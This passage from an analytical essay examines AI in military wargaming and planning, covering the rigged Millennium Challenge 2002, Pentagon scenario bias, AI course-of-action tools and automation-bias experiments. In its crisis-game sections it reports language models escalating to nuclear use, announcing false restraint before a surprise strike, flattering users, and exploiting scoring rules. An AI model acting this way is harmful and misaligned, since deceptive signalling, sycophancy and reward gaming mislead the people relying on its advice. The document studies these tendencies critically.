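Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that Congress required and US Joint Forces Command ran, produced a result that was very unwelcome to its sponsor. The exercise combined live troops with simulated forces to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through superior information and technology. More than 13,500 service members took part, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*.

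*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the wargame of that name. An American "blue" team of 350 faced a "red" team of 90, which played a country resembling Iraq or Iran and was led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. After blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. In the game, he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

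Airborne troops and Marines were waiting to carry out a live landing and had only a 36-hour window for it, so General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, ordered the exercise's controllers to refloat the fleet. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) records that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He wrote that they had reached this count by working backwards from the ships blue needed to continue.

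His report also describes something close to a proper test of the original result. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage from the missile hits. Someone then discovered that a fault in the linked simulations had stopped some of blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer reassessed the losses without any of the air-launched hits, and this spared only one cruiser. Blue would have lost most of those ships even without the fault.

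From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message required red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb blue's strikes, and allowed any that survived to be switched off in the model. When blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the controllers made red's troops on two of them surrender. Some errors in the models also favoured blue, which fired 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than the United States was due to own by then.

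The command acknowledged in its final report that the exercise's end state was scripted and that "this scripting ensured a blue team operational victory", but the public did not see the report for years. Officials said after the exercise that it had validated all 11 of its major concepts. AFCEA's magazine reported that it had "tested and validated" new ways of fighting, and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* an Air Force general described the success of his own service's concept.

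Van Riper was well placed to object, since Kernan had chosen him personally. He gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at the command and heard nothing back. The public learned of his complaint when someone leaked one of his emails to the Army Times. A researcher requested the report itself in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

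Zenko thinks that most retellings rely too heavily on Van Riper, and that the exercise's obligations to Congress made some of its faults inevitable. That seems fair when applied to the refloating, because thousands of troops were waiting and restarting the game was reasonable as long as the first result stayed on the record. The claim that the exercise had validated the concepts is much harder to excuse. Some players still learned a great deal. The defeated blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, set up at least 20 red teams in later commands, which is the sort of effect that Perla and McGrady value most.

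The episode also complicates the premise about authority, because people overruled the simulation once its output threatened the exercise. *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) recounts a similar case that didn't involve a computer. Umpires in the Japanese navy's game for the Battle of Midway cancelled the sinking of several carriers so as not to offend the officers who had planned the operation. In both cases the authority lay in the official verdict, and whoever controlled it could decide which outputs counted.

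### The Pentagon's shared scenarios

Organisations can avoid unwelcome results less openly by choosing the assumptions. During the 1990s each American service used its own methods to work out what forces it needed, and those methods tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was frustrated that he had no objective way to compare a Navy request for ships with an Air Force request for fighters. So in 2002 the Pentagon created Support for Strategic Analysis, a library of shared scenarios and baselines that all the services would start from.

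Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the services had used their role in drafting the shared products to get their favoured ships, aircraft and units into the starting point (*Defense Strategy*, 2019). The services' own studies then stayed close to that starting point and supported the forces they had already planned to buy.

The services also rarely ran sensitivity analyses, which change an assumption to see how much the result changes. All four tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready at the start of a war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. The readiness assumption resembles the hit rate of 0.79, except that the services had their own evidence against it.

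When senior leaders did order such a test, it could be useful. The Air Force used a model to vary how fast it would buy F-35 fighters and how much it would spend on munitions and base defence. It found that it could reduce risk if it kept F-35 purchases steady, rather than increasing them, and spent the savings on munitions. The Air Force had used the model to argue against buying its own most prominent aircraft faster, so analysis does not always serve its sponsor's interests.

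Three central Pentagon offices ran the process and could have challenged the services' results. But the Pentagon had no body for comparing rival studies across the services, and two of the three offices gave up on the process, one in 2012 and the other in 2015. The services kept using the scenarios, some of which were out of date. The Pentagon accepted all of GAO's recommendations but replied that the process was fundamentally sound but poorly implemented, and that the services routinely ran sensitivity analyses for internal use. That may well be true, but officials had also said that the services were reluctant to share studies that might endanger their forces, so the results of those analyses may not have reached the secretary of defense.

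Something close to reshaping in the strict sense happened years before any staff had a language model. The services wanted very detailed baselines because their campaign models required the data. The most detailed product took one to two years to build for a single threat, and analysts found it hard to vary. After the responsible office stopped making it, some of the detail moved into the concepts of operations, the documents that describe how the force would fight. These also became slower to write and harder to analyse. The models' input requirements had changed what a concept of operations had to contain, and this change persisted after the original product was discontinued.

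It is less clear how much the studies influenced decisions. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, a congressional staffer said that most decisions about the shape of the force had little or no analysis linking them to the new defence strategy. If that is right, the studies probably did more to protect existing programmes than to guide decisions.

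### Games with AI players

The Air Force wants AI agents to play on both sides of its wargames. In November 2025 it asked industry for systems in which agents represent "every entity", react to events in real time, and play against each other or with or against people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force department's director of studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools it uses to explore courses of action for "blue" forces "apply equally well on the 'red' side". He also hopes that agents with the personas of commanders and operators could add the fog of war, which the Air Force does not really know how to represent.

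RAND tried something similar more than forty years ago. *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games* (Davis and Williams, 1982) described a "Red Agent" and a "Blue Agent" that would choose between war plans. Davis later helped write the base-of-sand critique. The agents followed rule-based plans, so a sceptical officer could in principle look up the rule behind a move, which is not possible with a language model.

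Older game-playing AI was also impractical for most wargames. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry, found that the most impressive systems had to learn from huge numbers of simulated games. It estimated that one training run for a program that played chess and Go cost at least $250,000. A current language model can read a game's rules and start playing within hours.

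This makes results easier to produce but does not strengthen the evidence behind them. China has not fought a major war recently, so nobody has good data on how its commanders would make decisions in one. A persona of a Chinese general is therefore an assumption, much like the hit rate, and 10,000 games against it would measure very precisely only how that persona behaves. Niewood acknowledges that adversaries may think differently and says that the Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies on the problem. Using the same tools for both sides still carries a risk that Davis and Blumenthal identified in 1991. Western games had held Soviet units to speeds that Western officers thought realistic, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks. If the underlying model is biased, for example towards escalation, as language models have been in some crisis games, the bias will appear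 in every run and look like a finding.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment the centre held in Norway on 28 November 2025. In the first phase, a language model played an entire wargame by itself. Its account of the war was coherent, but it made critical procedural errors. Someone who read only that account might have thought the game was sound, which is roughly what Rubel meant by valid-looking garbage.

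In the second phase, people played with help from the model, which taught the rules well but was weak at applying them accurately. For the third phase, the team gave the model the rules in structured formats, and it followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

The centre's account gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Models have also improved a lot in the past year and probably make fewer such mistakes now. The third phase matters more to how planning may be reshaped, because the designers got better play by changing the form of the game to suit the machine. That is sensible if the structured rules cover everything the old ones did. But many professional games let an umpire allow a clever move that the rules don't cover, and this discretion is the part most likely to be lost when someone converts the rules into a schema.

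### Whether more repeatable games would help

Some reformers worry that wargames have too little influence. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, a policy brief from the advocacy group ARI, imagines a typical Pentagon game in which the invited generals send substitutes, the players learn a lot, and the report gets lost among other papers. ARI blames the way the department organises its games, saying that results often go unrecorded or unshared, each service plays separately, and nobody measures whether games change anything. AI could help to write varied scenarios, support the umpires and capture data from many games so that analysts could compare them.

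Admiral Chester Nimitz said that almost nothing in the Pacific war surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, because so many people at the Naval War College had wargamed it in so many ways. Much of the benefit came from repetition, which AI could make much cheaper. Jan Landsiedel, a wargaming specialist in the German armed forces, explained in Kayser-Bril's *Where the army does not use AI* that AI plays a very small role in wargames, partly because each game addresses its own question, which makes digitising it expensive. That cost should fall now that AI can write much of the software.

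Three of the college's current wargamers quote Nimitz's remark in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) to argue for caution. They point out that the games of the 1920s and 1930s were crude and that the officers' own thinking made them valuable. Players can question and dispute a human umpire's ruling that a carrier has survived a missile attack, but they often accept the same result from a model, even though its assumptions may be hidden in the code. Players may also start trying to "beat the machine". It would be particularly damaging if staffs then changed real war plans to defeat an enemy that exists only in the software.

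These are the judgements of experienced practitioners who offer no measurements and whose own department runs human games. They probably also overrate how open human umpires are. People made the rulings in Millennium Challenge, and Van Riper got no reply to his written objections. A simulation at least has inputs that somebody can change before running it again, if its owner allows it. Compton and colleagues themselves accept several uses of models, such as calculating the odds of likely engagements before a game, working out which sensors can detect which ships, and sorting the notes afterwards.

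Being able to repeat analyses easily would be most useful for the tests that the services neglected. Service officials told GAO that they had not explored alternatives because they had too few analysts and could usually make only marginal changes to their budgets. Other officials said that the services feared for their programmes. AI can largely remove the shortage of analysts, since an agent could vary the readiness assumption overnight and report how much the result changed. It does not address the services' fear for their programmes, and they can still withhold results they dislike.

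Who runs the games matters at least as much as the software. ARI wants a "Wargaming Czar" who reports to the defense secretary, sets data standards and requires every service to hand over its results. That would make it harder to suppress a game's results, but would give one office considerable power over which results count. Davis and Blumenthal rejected that kind of control when they proposed their own office in 1991. They feared that central approval of models would lead to "bureaucratic mischief", and preferred to fund rival models and publish where those models differed.

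## What AI systems tend to recommend and how good their plans are

The third premise of the argument for reshaping holds only if AI outputs have systematic tendencies as well as authority. The quality of the plans also matters, because staffs have little reason to depend on a system whose plans fail.

### The test at Nellis

The best public evidence on the quality of AI-generated plans comes from DASH 3, an experiment that the US Air Force's Shadow Operations Center-Nellis hosted in Las Vegas in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of it. Six companies and one in-house team supplied AI tools, which worked on the same kinds of problem as American, British and Canadian operators. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool counted as viable and tactically valid. The operators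 typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

These were tactical plans, for example for an air strike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" essentially means a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. A mediocre plan can meet that standard, and the scores don't measure how the plans would have fared against an enemy who reacted.

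The 97 per cent figure also comes from a single company that had prepared very thoroughly. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, says that this company had normalised all the data and translated the narrative text so that its software could use them. Richards and Arrington say the whole trial was a two-week sprint. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The simulation did not include weather, so people added its effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable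 plan.

The human score of 48 per cent is a poor guide to what an experienced staff can do on familiar ground, because the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, while "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund put it. The score may better indicate how a staff would perform in the first days of a war, when much would be unfamiliar.

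An earlier round, DASH 2, had shown a smaller gap in quality. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people but produced 30 times as many options. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would still have to check that all the plans were viable. If 10 per cent of those plans were not viable, reviewers would have to find about 30 bad ones for each problem.

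Despite these qualifications, the evidence from Nellis strongly suggests that AI can produce workable tactical options. The tools date from 2025, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. Many headquarters also skip planning steps, so a tool can be useful without matching an ideal staff.

### How COA-GPT turns a mission into a plan

The Air Force did not name the companies at Nellis, but *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the Army Research Laboratory, describes a comparable system in detail. They built it on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, and tested it on a river crossing in which American forces must cross from west to east over four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective.

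The system's standing instructions give the model the role of a military commander's assistant. They include short extracts from doctrine listing six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The staff then adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position.

The model must give each friendly unit one of two orders: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It must also write an overview of why the plan is feasible, worthwhile, suited to the mission and different from the alternatives. The software draws the plan on a map, an officer comments in ordinary language, and the model revises it. After approval, the software simulates the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II.

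Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The score added 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for every friendly unit lost or driven back across. Even without comments from an officer, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less than a human expert.

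COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert could react throughout. The enemy was also easy to plan against, because it took up fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew the same patrol every time.

Gallitelli objects that the scoring leaves out the confusion of real battle, the enemy's will and the effects on civilians, and may favour killing over manoeuvre. The point values support the last objection, since a unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed itself still adds 10 points to the plan. The menu of orders also has no order to wait, so the staff could not tell the guns to move an hour before the bridging equipment. The model cannot easily keep a reserve either, because every unit must have an order to move or attack. Gallitelli argues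 that putting doctrine into the prompt helps by making the quality of plans depend less on each planner's training. It probably also makes the plans more alike.

Other systems generate plans without language models. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish method that produces thousands of alternative plans for a battalion and uses field manuals to work out their likely results. There is little public evidence on how well any complete system performs. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes this to military secrecy and commercial restrictions.

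### Escalation in crisis games

Researchers have looked for tendencies mainly in simulated crises, because bad recommendations could do the most harm in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

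Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero without a deadline to 75 per cent with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

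The game may have encouraged escalation. In some scenarios, a leader who backed down was likely to lose allies, and one of the two sides had leaders who liked taking risks. No people played, so it is unclear whether they would have conceded more.

Models look far more restrained when they answer single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military planning software. They varied some of the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose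 nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. That is still far below 64 per cent, so the format probably matters as well. A model in Payne's games could lose ground turn after turn to an opponent that was also escalating, which a single question can't reproduce.

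Jensen and colleagues found that the country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear options were chosen in 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models often cited them. If it isn't, a model that plays North Korea in a wargame will have the same bias.

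A model can be dovish on one kind of question and hawkish on another. Gemini chose "no escalation" in a crisis more often than any other model, but it refused to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers.

The concern about escalation goes back to two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented countries, choosing from 27 possible actions over 14 simulated days, and ran each simulation ten times. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models in that study escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are several generations old,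 but few later studies have included human players for comparison.

### Unstable answers and agreeable ones

The same model often gives different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore give their commander opposite advice. Some of this variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Jensen and colleagues set it at 1, which allows a fair amount.

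Models can have systematic tendencies despite this instability. The answer an officer gets from asking once might be unusual, but a force that asks thousands of times gets something close to the model's average, and the averages differ between models. With GLM, that force would see nuclear options nearly three times as often as with ERNIE. Over time, the average would affect what officers expect a normal plan to contain.

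A model's answers may also match what the user seems to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because its answers were too flattering. There is much less evidence about sycophancy in military planning. COA-GPT followed an officer's comments and scored better as a result, but Goecks and Waytowich used the same two sensible comments throughout, so their test can't show whether the system would have flagged a foolish one. Jensen and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by adding sentences to the prompt that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear options rose significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, and the other five showed no significant change. However, a commander who is openly attached to a plan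 would apply a different kind of pressure from the added sentences.

### How alike the answers are

Two headquarters that use different models might still get much the same advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disagreed with most of this account. They found one dominant answer, the river, in 80.5 per cent of 750 responses, followed by many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Jiang and colleagues had counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score passed a threshold, but 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different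 ideas also passed it because they answered the same prompt. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many would probably have said "river" too.

Business strategy is closer to military planning. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models seven common dilemmas and varied the details of the company. The models mostly favoured standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Levina writes that, across thousands of simulations, the models "almost uniformly" picked the same fashionable strategies regardless of context. In military planning, a similar bias might be a preference for manoeuvre over attrition whatever the terrain, but nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this.

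How much the models differ depends heavily on the question. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, nearly every answer from every model was no, and none of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. A force that buys models from several companies could therefore get independent advice on some questions but the same advice from each model on others.

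### Plans that refuse nothing

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes a tendency that none of these experiments measured. In his experience, language models produce plans with evenly weighted objectives and long, orderly lists of tasks. But a campaign has more objectives than its resources can support, so a commander has to put one ahead of the others and accept that some will suffer. Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that headquarters now most lack "the willingness to say no". The models' plans look complete and are easy to defend, and staff can brief them before anyone has decided what to give up.

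At the river, for instance, a draft plan might include artillery support for the feint in the north, the crossing in the south and the defence of the bridge. Each is reasonable, but if the division has enough guns for only two, the commander has to refuse one. A tidy draft makes it easier to put off that decision.

Denzel bases this on regular use of language models in live planning, including Claude through the Maven system. His team asked models to describe the headquarters' purpose, which combines military readiness, managing the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy. Each description was tidy but failed in a different place. The planners learned from these failures and advised the commander to accept three separate roles rather than force them into one. He therefore recommends using AI to produce several competing versions quickly, then showing the commander where each one fails.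 An account of planning teams in War on the Rocks likewise found models most obviously useful for generating a range of ideas, but adds that a team must restructure itself to get the most out of them.

Denzel calls the problem "structural, not technical" and says that better data or prompts can't fix it. He is making two claims. The first is that a commander must choose the priority and answer for it, however good the software gets. The second is that models tend to avoid priorities, which sounds like a default that an officer could change by asking for a plan that sacrifices something. His example supports this reading, because he says that the models' descriptions usually failed by favouring one role over another. He gives no counts and doesn't compare these plans with ones that staffs wrote alone. He recognises that human committees also produce plans in which everything is a priority,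 but his argument that AI makes such plans much easier to produce seems hard to dispute.

### What better models will and won't change

Many of the faults in these tests are ordinary engineering problems. In DASH 2, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. COA-GPT's heavy losses would probably fall if the model could issue new orders during the battle, which current AI agents can do easily. Better models can also handle untidy spreadsheets with less help. Objections to AI planning based on its invalid plans or invented facts will probably get weaker every year.

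Users can change other tendencies without waiting for a better model. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ten runs per condition. When they asked it to think privately about ways to reduce risk before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Setting the temperature close to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. These findings are good reasons to doubt that any particular bias is permanent.

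But a correction only helps if somebody knows it is needed, and the corrected system has its own tendencies. Elbaum and Panter's instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. If a force added a similar instruction to every headquarters' standard prompt, all its plans would become more cautious at once, even where caution is a mistake. The lower temperature also narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. A staff would welcome that as greater reliability, but it makes the model's advice easier to predict.

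A better model may still show the tendencies that come from missing information, such as how an enemy general thinks, or from the choice of goal. Given a scoring rule like COA-GPT's, a more capable model will pursue it more effectively, including by trading one unit for another where the rule allows it.

### When the enemy can predict a good plan

A tendency can cause trouble even when it leads to good plans. In the river-crossing example, suppose the enemy can defend only one site strongly and the division's chances of success are as follows.

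| | Enemy defends the north | Enemy defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Division crosses in the north | 40% | 90% |
| Division crosses in the south | 70% | 30% |

If the enemy is equally likely to defend the north or the south, crossing in the north succeeds 65 per cent of the time and crossing in the south 50 per cent. A planning tool that maximises the average success rate will correctly recommend the north. But if every division with the same tool crosses in the north, the enemy will learn to defend it, and the success rate there will fall to 40 per cent.

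A division that made itself unpredictable by choosing at random, crossing in the north four times out of nine, would succeed about 57 per cent of the time wherever the enemy waited. That is lower than 65 per cent, and always crossing in the north remains the better policy unless the enemy can predict it well enough to defend the north at least two-thirds of the time.

An enemy can exploit the tool even if its answers vary. The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test compared time to a river in about 80 per cent of cases. If the tool recommended the north that often, an enemy who always defended the north would hold the division to 46 per cent. Tests that rate each plan separately, as the one at Nellis did, can't detect this problem, because each crossing in the north looks like a good plan.

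Headquarters that use the same tool can all make the same mistakes. If ten divisions each have a 60 per cent chance of success and plan independently, it is very unlikely that all ten will fail. If their plans all depend on the same wrong assumption, the chance that all ten fail could be as high as 40 per cent, although the average number of successes would still be six.

An enemy can learn a tool's habits by buying or downloading similar models, giving them the published American doctrine and seeing what they recommend. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes software that holds one side's plan fixed and generates the other side's best responses, which an enemy could use to prepare its reply in advance. The enemy would still lack the division's intelligence reports and the exact prompt, and models that give contradictory answers from one run to the next are harder to copy.

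Payne's games include an example of a predictable player losing. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely push harder. That confidence hurt them in the games with deadlines. In one of these, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

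Human staffs are predictable too, because they learn the same doctrine at the same schools. The Norwegian student teams often arrived at similar plans without any AI. But countries have sometimes depended on departing from the predictable plan. *Beyond Linear Planning* argues that Finland could not have survived the Winter War of 1939 if it had chosen static trench warfare over mobility, counterattacks and use of the local terrain.

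AI can also find moves that people would not expect. An article in War on the Rocks describes a move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns mainly from what people have written. A staff could ask a language model for 20 different plans and pick one of the good ones at random, which would take almost no effort. But the same article predicts that commanders will struggle to trust plans they can't explain in familiar terms. A headquarters might therefore choose the plan closest to its doctrine even when its software finds surprising ones.

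## Deference to the machine by individuals, teams and organisations

A bias in planning software does little harm if officers notice and correct for it. The fourth premise of the argument for reshaping is that they don't do so reliably. Experiments on individuals support this only in part, because soldiers often reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Researchers know much less about planning teams, and for whole organisations they have a few accident investigations and one ambitious theory.

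### What West Point cadets did with an algorithm's advice

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

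Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they played ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and then decided whether to change it. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

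The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both percentages are out of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

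Cadets also matched their trust more closely to the adviser's likely reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had a record of extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it didn't. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error to automation bias, occurs when a person rejects an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm would do better. Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as aversion. Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

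Those two percentages are probably inflated. The paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and algorithmic advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 easy rounds with algorithmic advice. The paper's 516 cadet trials are almost all of these, so they seem to include many in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and sensibly kept her answer. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they would have rejected roughly half of the correct advice that contradicted them and accepted roughly a tenth of the wrong advice that did. Aversion would still be the more common error.

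The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. These may matter more in planning, because an officer can't check a factor that the software never showed her. The cadets also had no commander waiting, no colleagues to persuade and only a little course credit at stake.

### Trust and distrust in other experiments

Other research on military AI has also found more distrust than warnings about automation bias would suggest. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how people respond to recommendations from a close replica of an AI targeting system. The summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful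 evaluations.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if people kept a degree of control and if it came under international oversight. Lushenko concludes that these officers do not defer uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and officers who intend to be careful may behave differently when they are tired.

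Some people may not consult the machine's answer at all. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes realistic simulations in which participants made decisions about lethal force. The results cast doubt on most researchers' assumption that people give a decision aid's output at least some consideration.

Most of these tests concern the decision to strike, where a mistake may kill someone at once. Much staff work consists of smaller choices, such as which facts to put in a summary, and these may arouse less suspicion. Language models may also be harder to resist than older automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons. The models explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible, and they write in the same voice about every subject, so users can't easily judge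 answers in fields they have no way of checking. The paper also cites an older review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip verification when they are busy with other tasks.

Medicine has better evidence on experts who use language models. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI as a source of second opinions, summarises several trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they were not automatically better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether it supplied the first opinion or the second, again with no automatic advantage over the AI alone. In another study, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

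Explanations may therefore make people more willing to accept good recommendations without helping them reject bad ones. The trials in which doctors did no better than the model alone suggest that simply having people correct the machine more often may not improve decisions, because an expert who overrules a good model will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Planning teams and GPT-4o

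Officers plan in groups, so one might catch what another misses. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in which this happened late or not at all. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product then running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 18 July 2025, a team on a course for theatre army staffs played a game about the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, it asked the AI system Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and thirty minutes into play the team realised it was flawed. One member defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay in changing the plan nearly cost the team the game.

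That remark shows automation bias in the strong form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because the team already had the evidence against the plan. The first proposal had also anchored the group, meaning that it biased their later thinking in its favour. However, the others had noticed the flaw, so the team corrected the machine, though late.

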